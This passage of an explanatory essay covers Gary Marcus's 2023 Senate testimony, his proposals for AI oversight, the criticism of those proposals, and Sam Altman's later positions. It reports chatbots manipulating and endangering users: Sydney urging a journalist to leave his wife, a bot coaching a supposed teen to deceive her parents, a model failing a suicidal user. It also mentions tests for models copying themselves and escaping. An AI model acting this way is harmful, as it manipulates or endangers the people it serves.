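# Gary Marcus's May 2023 Senate testimony and his later verdict on it

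## What happened at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind modern AI. On 16 May 2023 he testified about AI before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Marcus asked for outside review of AI systems before their release, a national agency and an international body, and Altman endorsed much of this. Exactly two years later, Marcus wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that almost nothing discussed at the hearing had happened, and that he probably should not have believed Altman.

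The hearing was titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". It was led by Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Blumenthal opened with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he explained that software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He then wondered aloud what he would have heard if he had asked for an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.

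### Social media and Section 230

Senators expressed regret about social media throughout the morning. Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice with the platforms and had failed to seize the moment. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, noted that it had passed four bills on the abuse of children through social media only the week before, after the problem had gone almost two decades without attention.

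Much of the regret concerned Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, explained the law by comparing a platform to a billboard. He said the victim of a slander can sue the slanderer, but Congress decided that the victim could not sue the company that owned the billboard, so that the internet could flourish. He then described a mother who complains to a platform three times that other users are bullying her child, gets no reply, loses the child to suicide and cannot sue. All three witnesses agreed that they did not want a repeat of that.

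It is unclear whether Section 230's liability shield covers chatbots, because a chatbot composes its text. Marcus distinguished between "reproducing content and generating content". Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection and that Section 230 was not the right framework. Hawley wanted a statute declaring that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI and giving injured people a federal right to sue AI companies. Marcus called the declaration an important start but doubted that lawsuits would be enough. He said that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has no good way to deal with large-scale misinformation. He also noted that nobody had yet established whether Section 230 applied.

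### How Marcus came to policy

Marcus had been working on policy for only three months when he testified. He had founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought, and for a decade had written mostly about AI's technical weaknesses. In 2023 he mainly criticized large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from the patterns in an enormous body of writing. He told the senators that Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had led him to turn to policy.

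Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The first press reports were favorable. Then Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* talked with the chatbot for two hours, and it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Marcus had expected such systems to make things up, but he was surprised that Microsoft left this one on the market. In 2016 the company had released another chatbot, Tay, which began producing Nazi slogans, and had taken it down within 12 hours, Marcus later recalled in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Meta had also withdrawn a model called Galactica.

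That same month, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, blamed the change on Microsoft's competition with Google. They rejected both a ban on AI research and the status quo, under which any company could release AI to any number of people overnight. Instead, they wanted governments to let research continue but pause large-scale release until they had a safety framework modelled on drug trials, which start small and grow as evidence comes in. Marcus also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4.

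Marcus thought little of these systems' abilities but was still alarmed by them. He told TechCrunch in the week of the hearing that current AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and did not threaten humanity's survival, but that it did threaten democracy. On this view, unreliability is itself a hazard once a hundred million people use the product.

### Three opening positions

The witnesses disagreed about what the law should regulate. Altman suggested requiring developers to get a government license, which could be revoked, to build or release AI models above "a threshold of capabilities". He would have combined licensing with compulsory testing.

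Montgomery asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which IBM calls "precision regulation". The law would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI, and for high-risk uses would assess their systems for bias and other effects on the public. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that the same tool can write a funny joke or material for an election fraud, and she did not know how regulating by use would separate the two.

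Marcus cared most about who would check AI systems. He said the big companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us", and with so much money at stake he saw no reason to. His proposal amounts to pre-release review, in which independent scientists would examine an AI system in something like a clinical trial, and its developer could release it widely only if it passed. In time, he also wanted a neutral international body for AI safety, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman's licence could include such a review, but a licence alone would not ensure that the examiners were independent.

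### The risks Marcus named

Most of the dangers on Marcus's list came from systems already in use. He began with persuasion, saying that AI would produce convincing lies at a scale nobody had seen and that chatbots would also shape opinions without their users noticing. For the second claim he cited a *Wall Street Journal* article on chatbots that altered people's political beliefs, and a study it drew on, which he noted had not yet passed peer review. Nobody has to intend this effect, because a model's slant depends on the text used to train it. OpenAI had not told the public what text it used for GPT-4.

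A chatbot had also falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Marcus said that once people know machines can fabricate evidence, anybody can deny anything. A lawyer had told him the previous Friday that defendants were starting to dismiss plaintiffs' legitimate evidence as made up.

For medical and psychological advice, Marcus gave the example of a suicide in which an open-source language model "seems to have played a role". The model's replies included a question about why the person had not acted earlier, but never a referral to human help. Another system, open to millions of children, gave a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on deceiving her parents so that she could go away with a 31-year-old man. Later that morning, Marcus asked for tight regulation of medical advice and expressed worry about people who use chatbots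 as "ersatz therapists".

Marcus said that Auto-GPT frightened him. Outside programmers had built this open-source software within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT, and it gave a language model direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Marcus thought search was probably harmless, but he was less comfortable with systems that could order equipment or chemicals. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

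His last worry was concentrated power. He described it to Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey as "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies use data nobody else can see to influence what people believe. His example was OpenAI, which had begun with a promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and seven years later, he said, was largely beholden to Microsoft.

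Several of these examples are single incidents, which show that such failures had happened but are little evidence of how common they were. Marcus had a more direct demonstration of mass-produced lies, but he included it only in his written statement to the subcommittee, which opens with a fake news story made by GPT-4. He also wrote that, to his knowledge, OpenAI had not submitted to the independent audits it endorsed, which are tests by experts who work for neither the developer nor the regulator.

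Marcus said neither thing aloud. Altman, who spoke first, had told the senators that OpenAI engages outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before every release. When Marcus called for evaluation before release, he added, "And I'm glad that Sam mentioned that." The line is missing from the text of the speech that *TIME* published as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, so he probably added it on the spot as a courtesy. Still, a senator who had only listened would have thought the two men agreed, and none of the senators asked Altman who the auditors were.

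### His forecasts

When Blumenthal asked about jobs, Marcus said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, would replace a large fraction of human work but was not close: "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He gave the figure tentatively, having just said that nobody knew whether the upheaval in work would take 10 years or 100. Asked later about self-improving systems, he said that much more self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20, because researchers had not yet invented some of the basic methods.

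By December 2026 Marcus's figure of 50 years looked far too long. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. That is a forecast based on Legg's own definition of AGI, but it comes from inside a leading laboratory. If it is anywhere near right, Marcus was wrong by decades. His range for self-improvement was wide enough to include what followed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing much of the company's code, though people still supervised that work, so it falls short of a machine that improves itself unaided. None of this weakens his case for oversight, which was based on systems that already existed, and a shorter timetable would, if anything, have made oversight more urgent.

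### The mood in the room

Durbin called the day historic. He said he could not remember large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Altman had dined with dozens of members of Congress the night before, Fortune (2023) reported. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations.

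Marcus at first pressed Altman. He told Blumenthal that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and that it was not unemployment. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Near the end, Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity about those fears. He told the senators that he had sat this close to Altman only once before, and that the sincerity was "very apparent physically" in a way that television did not convey.

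The hearing "far exceeded my own expectations", Marcus said in a television interview the next day, according to Bloomberg's *AI Leader Sees a Rare Chance in Congress for Wins on Regulation* (2023). He praised the senators for taking up the matter only six months after ChatGPT's success. In 2025 he remembered that nearly everybody in the room had seemed to be "on the same page". The transcript supports him on the seriousness of the discussion and the lack of party quarrels, but the participants agreed less about remedies than he remembered. Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, and Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate.

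Other observers disliked the friendliness. Fung (2023), in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, wrote that Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress". Newsio carried a report in which Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, described the senators' praise as close to "celebrity worship". Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, found it ironic that people rushing such systems into commercial use were voicing concern about the harms.

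West also objected to the harms the hearing focused on. She told The Verge that AI executives talk about future systems to postpone accountability, and the outlet noted that nobody at the hearing had mentioned AI-driven surveillance. Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* similarly complained in a WNYC radio interview, *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, that the senators had dwelt on machines that might become too clever and neglected the faults of those already in use.

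This description of the morning is hard to reconcile with the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The senators spent most of their time on elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children's safety. Altman remarked that the discussion had mostly been about current risks, and Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". The complaint about deference is better supported. Oremus pointed out that the subcommittee had not invited the researchers from Google's ethical AI team who had warned some years earlier about bias and energy use in large language models. Of the three witnesses, only Marcus did not appear on behalf of a company.

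## What did Marcus ask Congress to create, and what were the objections?

Marcus set out his proposal in pieces, in answer to different senators. He gave the most complete version to John Kennedy, who asked each witness for two or three reforms they would impose as "queen or king for a day" and told Marcus he wanted specifics.

Marcus gave Senator Kennedy three proposals. The first was a safety review before wide release, "like we use with the FDA", the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. The second was a nimble agency to monitor AI products before and after release, with authority to recall them. The third was funding for research into trustworthy AI, including systems that can reason about what they are doing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, when Kennedy doubted whether he agreed with the safety review,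 Marcus replied, "You didn't ask for three that you would agree with."

Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for a tool with so many uses, so Marcus described the review to her. A developer would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to release, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside scientists would then judge whether the developer had addressed enough of the risks. Marcus said he was no expert on agencies and that the country would probably need elements of several. In his written statement to the subcommittee, he asked for a "clinical trial-like" evaluation and never named the FDA. Unlike the FDA, which can forbid a sale, a clinical trial only collects evidence.

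Dick Durbin asked which existing agency could cope with AI. Marcus said that several could help, including the Federal Trade Commission, but that the country probably needed "a Cabinet-level organization" because AI posed many risks and was moving fast. Such an organization would rank above the FDA, his own model, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

Marcus added details a month later in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his answers to senators' written questions. He suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point, with a commissioner and directors for different kinds of AI or risks, such as cybercrime and state-sponsored disinformation. The agency would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in the law. He also proposed that, after perhaps three years, AI systems unable to identify the sources of their output should lose legal access to copyrighted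 work. This was more drastic than anything in his spoken testimony.

Marcus's answers in June use "licensing" in a new sense. Hirono had heard that a developer would earn a licence by making a good safety case. Marcus now wanted AI systems licensed and watermarked so that people could trace harm to whoever was liable. A simple register might achieve that, and Congress could have adopted one without giving anybody the power to block a release.

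### Research, release and scale

Marcus told Josh Hawley that he took the pause letter he had signed "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment "until we have good safety cases", as he had in his article with Rempel Garner. When Richard Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not stop, Marcus agreed that the country had to keep pace in research. He said a company might release a product to 1 million or 10 million people, but not to 100 million or a billion, and might then find the risks in time to "close the barn doors before the horses leave". In his written answers, he proposed requiring only simple registration for small research releases, with more scrutiny as the audience grew.

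This is the most practical part of his plan. It largely spares small companies and university laboratories, and some people can benefit from a product while examiners are still studying it. But audience size is a good measure of danger only for some harms. Bad medical advice does more damage as more people read it, but a system that helps make a toxin can be dangerous with only one user. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the law should draw its line, Sam Altman preferred a test of what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposed staging release by recipient, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first. That seems a better rule for cyberattacks than one based on audience size.

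### Auto-GPT under the proposed rules

Marcus's own example was Auto-GPT, the open-source software that had frightened him. He never worked through how all the steps of his plan would apply to it, and doing so shows a difficulty with the plan.

The programmers would have submitted a safety case before a wide release. Reviewers would have asked whether a criminal could use the software to break into computers, and what would stop it from ordering chemicals without a person's approval. If the answers were promising but incomplete, the agency might have allowed release to a limited number of users. It would then have watched for break-ins involving Auto-GPT and ordered a recall if they accumulated.

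Programmers who publish open-source code cannot limit its release to a million users, because anybody can copy it, and no recall would reach all the copies. Monitoring would have been difficult too. Marcus told Cory Booker that the tools to detect a broad rise in cybercrime probably did not exist yet. The agency's best option would have been to act through OpenAI, because Auto-GPT sent its requests to OpenAI's models and the company could have cut it off. Even that would fail with a model that people can download and run themselves. Nearly everything therefore depends on the first review, which would have to cover the underlying model and anticipate what strangers might build on it a few weeks later.

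### The international body

Durbin also asked how a US agency could deal with AI from abroad. Marcus had already proposed an answer in an April 2023 *Economist* article with Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer science researcher. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, supported by governments, companies and universities, to work on rules and technical solutions. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* reported that they cited as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, and the much milder International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states.

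At the hearing, Marcus proposed an AI body modeled on CERN, which would pool money and scientists. In 2023 he recalled, in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, that he had first suggested one in 2017, for medical AI, because some problems were too complex for single laboratories and not profitable enough for the big companies. Altman's model was the IAEA, and a version for AI would set standards and carry out inspections. He thought the United States could bring other countries along through its power over AI companies and the supply of chips.

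Marcus told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understands the full breadth of harm, and his research proposal follows from that view. He said developers compare each request with examples that people have labelled, and the examples never cover enough. A regulator can keep a bad system off the market, but somebody still has to invent a better one. A shared laboratory would be easier to set up than an inspectorate because it would not need access to any company's or country's secrets, but without that access it could not stop a reckless developer. Lindsey Graham told Altman that no world body would get this right without dealing with China.

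Marcus had no plan for the diplomacy. He told Durbin that how to give such a body authority over every country was "probably over my pay grade", and he told Chris Coons of Delaware that he was "still feeling my way" on which organization should convene the talks. He argued that companies would want global rules because otherwise they might have to train some 190 expensive models, one for each country. That was an exaggeration, since developers can adapt a trained model to local law with filters or some further training.

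The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the whole idea in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, warning that an empowered government could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. This is a serious concern for an inspectorate with a say over content, but much less so for a research laboratory.

### How well the drug comparison works

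The FDA got its power to keep drugs off the market after a medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1937 a company sold a liquid treatment for strep throat that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The company had tested it for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what was left. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, and that in 1962 it also required clinical trials of effectiveness.

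Today a drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, usually starting with a few dozen and ending with hundreds or thousands. FDA staff review the results, and monitoring continues after approval. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. It first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968 but did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the kind of review Marcus proposed.

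A chatbot has no stated use, and the FDA has itself run into this problem. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how it should regulate medical devices that contain generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reported that the agency's discussion paper cited two studies that found the technology "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. One option in the paper resembles the licensing of doctors. A device would first take what Digital Health Insights called a kind of "board exam" and then show in clinical use that it performs as intended.

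Under that option, the FDA would test the finished device, as configured for its users, rather than the general model inside it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that a separate filing could describe the general model but would not authorize it for any medical use. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency was also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA's approach to generative AI thus focused on particular uses, and the agency was considering a weaker check before release than the one Marcus had in mind.

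*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that drug researchers can establish that a treatment works without fully knowing how. Opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to testing AI than it sounds. The larger problem is that developers update AI systems, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same, so a trial's results may not apply to the current version. An AI system's effects also depend on where people use it.

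There is also no obvious substitute for intended use when a regulator has to decide which general models to examine. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) found that such models share little beyond technical properties, such as size and computing power, which do not correspond to any particular application of concern. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concluded that the FDA's method translates best to finished applications. The institute saw "potentially intractable challenges" for the underlying models, above all the need to identify every possible harm in advance, and suggested that financial regulators' handling of systemic risk might be a better guide.

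The same study found that the FDA has the most power over companies before a product goes on sale and much less afterwards, when it must rely on surveillance and recalls. That is a good reason to review products before release, as Marcus proposed, even if the review cannot cover everything.

*Certified Safe* tries to make the idea workable by borrowing from aircraft certification. While a model was still in training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements, and the developer would then run an experiment to show that the model met each one. This replaces the question of intended use with narrower ones, such as whether the model can help an amateur make a weapon. It also covers a gap in Marcus's plan, which starts at release and so would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list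 of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them. The approach could work for a few severe dangers, but it would do little about false accusations or bad therapy, which Marcus had also complained of. Reviewers could examine those better in particular products.

### Delay, speech and politics

Critics returned to the FDA comparison in May 2026, after Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, suggested that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argued that the agency's caution kills people who don't get drugs in time, and that officials escape blame for those deaths. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts 10 to 15 months.

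Those 10 to 15 years include the laboratory work and the trials. The FDA's review is far shorter, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that its median length fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after 2012. Even so, a ten-month review would take up most of a model's commercial life, so an AI agency would have to work much faster than the FDA does. Staged release would make the delay less of a problem, because millions of people could use the product in the meantime.

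Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicted that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted that worries about AI and cybersecurity were legitimate but rejected government approval as the solution. Neither objection is decisive, because reviewing only a few large releases would be far less burdensome than reviewing every product.

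Free speech is a harder question for Congress. Chatbots produce text, and critics think a drug-style approval process looks like prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which US courts rarely allow. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules would be constitutional. A rule about whether a system can break into computers would be easier to defend than one about what it says on politics, though Marcus worried about both.

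The Cato Institute (2026), another libertarian think tank, warned that an AI version of the FDA could punish companies the government disliked. Marcus's outside scientists would offer some protection, but only if the law made their findings public and required the agency to give reasons for overruling them, conditions he did not discuss.

### Who would regulate, and with what

Christina Montgomery of IBM thought existing regulators should handle most AI regulation. She told Coons that they had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency could delay action on present risks. She said a lender that discriminates is already responsible, whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. Graham was incredulous that anyone could want no agency for such a transformative technology. Coons replied that the existing bodies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. When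 Booker asked whether she could imagine also needing a specialized agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

Her position was stronger than it seemed that morning. The FDA's method works for particular uses, and regulators of medicine or banking already know the uses in their fields. But no existing regulator was responsible for a tool like Auto-GPT, which could be used for any purpose. Marcus's written answers allowed for both existing regulators and a new agency, which would coordinate them and handle what they missed.

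Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". Marcus wanted independent scientists to supply some of the expertise, and an enforcement arm able to inspect models and their training data. That would still take a large budget. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, had $15 million a year. Sexton considered this too little for systematic work and wanted at least $100 million.

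Companies could pay for their own reviews, as drug makers partly do through fees to the FDA. The AI Now Institute found that these fees keep the reviews properly funded but also give the industry leverage, because the FDA has to account to the companies for its budget.

This is one route to the danger Hawley had warned of, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to oversee. Marcus had raised it himself when Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency. He feared "greenwashing", in which rules accomplish nothing except to keep out small companies that cannot afford to comply. His light treatment of small releases would help those companies. Independent reviewers would also help guard against capture, though they would need pay and access to the models, and whoever controlled their pay or access could pressure them.

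Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, doubted that government or the courts could manage AI alone. She proposed licensing individual AI engineers, as states license doctors, and holding them to professional standards. An engineer who refused an unsafe release could then appeal to the profession, but the employer would still decide what to sell.

### Would lawsuits be enough?

Hawley's alternative to an agency was to "just let people sue you". When Marcus objected that lawsuits would be slow, Hawley asked whether he really thought they would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley then said the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits. In written answers the following month, he asked for a law making companies responsible for harms they cause indirectly,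 such as when others use their tools to mass-produce misinformation.

He returned to the exchange in September 2026. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complained that investors such as Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks were using a reasonable demand for liability to argue against regulation. He wrote that aviation has and needs both, and noted that Hawley had by then come to support both.

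Drugs are another example, since FDA approval does not generally end a company's responsibility for harm, and patients may still be able to sue after a drug has gone on sale. Lawsuits alone are difficult for people harmed by AI because they have to show what the system did, that it caused the injury and that the developer should have prevented it, while developers hold most of the evidence. A safety case would put some of that evidence on record before anybody was hurt. Lawsuits can address failures the reviewers missed, and they do not depend on an agency's willingness to act. Hawley was right that Congress could open the courts without building a new institution, but a family suing over a chatbot's advice would have a much better chance if the law had already required the chatbot's maker to test for that danger.

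## Did Sam Altman keep to what he told the Senate?

Altman kept to some of what he told the Senate. But by May 2025 he had reversed his position on the main question, whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. With OpenAI's proposals of September 2026, he returned only partly to his original position.

Altman gave his fullest answer when Kennedy asked about reforms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild". He also wanted independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. When Graham asked whether he favored an agency, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic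 about that". Peter Welch remarked that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a license, and Altman called that a great analogy.

Only some of what Altman told the Senate was a commitment he could later break. A witness who recommends a law has not promised to recommend it forever, and a claim about his own finances is true or false on the day he makes it.

| What Altman said in May 2023 | Kind of statement | What happened by December 2026 | Does the record support a charge of reversal? |
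|---|---|---|---|
| An agency should license the most capable models | Policy position | He opposed government approval in 2025 and June 2026; OpenAI asked for mandatory tests in September 2026 | Yes, on approval |
| The law should require independent audits | Policy position | OpenAI opposed a California bill that included them in 2024 and backed others in 2026 | For a time |
| The world needs common standards, with the US leading | Policy position | OpenAI still favored a US-led global framework | No |
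| OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection | Statement of fact | OpenAI invoked Section 230 in a 2025 lawsuit | Yes, by the company |
| Creators deserve control and should benefit | Policy position | OpenAI paid some publishers but argued for a right to train without permission | Largely |
| He had no equity in OpenAI | Statement of fact | He had a small indirect interest when he spoke | No, but the answer was incomplete |
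| OpenAI had no advertising model, but "I wouldn't say never" | Statement of fact, with intent left open | ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in 2026 | No |
| OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months | Statement of intent | GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | No |

### Advertising, GPT-5 and Section 230

Altman's answer about advertising matters more than the table suggests. He told Ossoff, who had been asking about children, that OpenAI tried not to design its products to hold people's attention, that it was so short of computer chips that "the less people use our products, the better", and that it did not depend on advertising. Altman had told Booker that he might someday want advertisements, so he broke no promise when ChatGPT began carrying them. But he had given the senators a reason not to worry, and that reason no longer held.

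Altman's statement about GPT-5 seems to have been accurate. In November 2023, just inside the six months it covered, he told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was working on the model, but work on a model begins well before its main training run. There is no public evidence that the training started before the six months ended.

Section 230 is a worse case for OpenAI. At the hearing, Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that the law does not cover generative AI, and Altman did not dispute it. In November 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers had argued, among other things, that Section 230 barred the claims brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lawyers often plead every defense they can find, and Altman was describing the company's position as of 2023. Still, Graham had asked him about Section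 230 right after describing a mother who could not sue over her child's suicide.

Altman also told Graham that there needed to be "clear responsibility by the companies". OpenAI later supported a state bill limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, warned of inconsistent state rules and asked for a single federal framework. A limit on liability is compatible with some responsibility, but it seems unlikely to be what Graham thought Altman meant.

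### Equity and the startup fund

Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," and said he did the job because he loved it. In the 2025 essay, Marcus called this a pretense. He wrote that Altman had failed to disclose an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, and had "conveniently" not mentioned that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies.

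OpenAI has answered both points. By late 2023 it had acknowledged the Y Combinator interest in its public description of its corporate structure, saying that the interest came from a small investment made before Altman worked at OpenAI full time. In 2024 it told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up and was always meant to be temporary. Altman gave up control of the fund that spring.

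The stake was probably too small to influence him, and "no equity" was accurate for shares he held directly. But Altman offered the answer as evidence that money was not his motive, and he could have given a fuller one in a single sentence. His failure to mention the fund is harder to excuse. Kennedy had not asked about it, so leaving it out did not make Altman's answer false. But Helen Toner, who was on the board that briefly fired him in November 2023, later said that he had not told the board he owned the fund either. Her account supports Marcus's complaint about candor more than anything in the Senate transcript does.

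### What creators got

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Altman how OpenAI would treat musicians. He said that creators deserved control over how their work is used, and that "no matter what the law is" they should get a significant benefit from the technology. When she asked him to commit to not training on copyrighted songs without consent, he replied that Jukebox, the music system she had mentioned, was only a research release, and he never gave the commitment.

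OpenAI went on to sign licensing deals with the Associated Press, News Corp and other publishers, so some owners did benefit. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool that would give creators control over whether their work was used in training, but OpenAI missed its own deadline of 2025. In March 2025 the company urged the White House to protect training on copyrighted material as fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses without permission or payment.

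Marcus described this as pushing for "free training materials and exemption from copyright laws". "Exemption" is too strong, because OpenAI was arguing for a broad reading of fair use, which is part of copyright law. "Free training materials" is accurate for everyone without a licensing deal. Artists who cannot refuse to have their work used for training do not have the control that Altman had said they deserved.

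### From Brussels to Sacramento

Marcus wrote that OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was telling Congress he supported regulation. *TIME* published the evidence in June 2023. The main document dates from September 2022, eight months before the hearing. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself. About a week after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

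None of this strictly contradicts his testimony. He had asked for rules on models more capable than those of 2023, and the EU was considering obligations for models that already existed. But Blumenthal had described the pattern at the end of the hearing, saying that many industries tell senators, "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules." He added that he thought the willingness in the room was genuine.

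California's bill SB 1047 was a better test, because it resembled what Altman had recommended. It would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic dangers and hire outside auditors, though it did not require a license. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed it in a letter, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered that he doubted Congress would act. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* also quotes his view that the bill would only require large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing".

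Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency at the hearing. But no such agency existed or was expected. OpenAI was opposing a bill weaker than what Altman had recommended to the Senate, in favor of federal legislation that Congress had not passed. The governor vetoed the bill.

A year later, OpenAI was still trying to limit what California could require of it. It had by then announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act (OpenAI, 2025). This was a marked change from the earlier threat to leave Europe. In a letter that August, the company asked California to align its rules with such standards. According to PYMNTS, it wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

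### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the EU and require heavy-handed prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules, and that he would accept a single, light-touch federal framework.

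The question was loaded. The EU does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release, and a person could favor licensing only the most dangerous systems while rejecting the process Cruz described. Altman did not draw that distinction. He came closest to explaining the change when he was asked at the same hearing whether self-regulation was enough. He said it was not, but that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

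In the essay, published eight days later, Marcus wrote that Altman "is no longer talking about AI regulation, he is actively resisting it." The first claim goes further than the testimony supports, since Altman had endorsed a federal framework, though a light one. Marcus was right about the license, which Altman had recommended to one Senate committee and, two years later, did not defend before another.

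The clearest evidence came in June 2026. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking, but not requiring, companies to give the government their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman spent that week urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off. He asked them instead for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Her account relies on unnamed people familiar with his message, so the wording may not be his, but the substance fits what he had told Cruz in public.

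### The caveat about future systems

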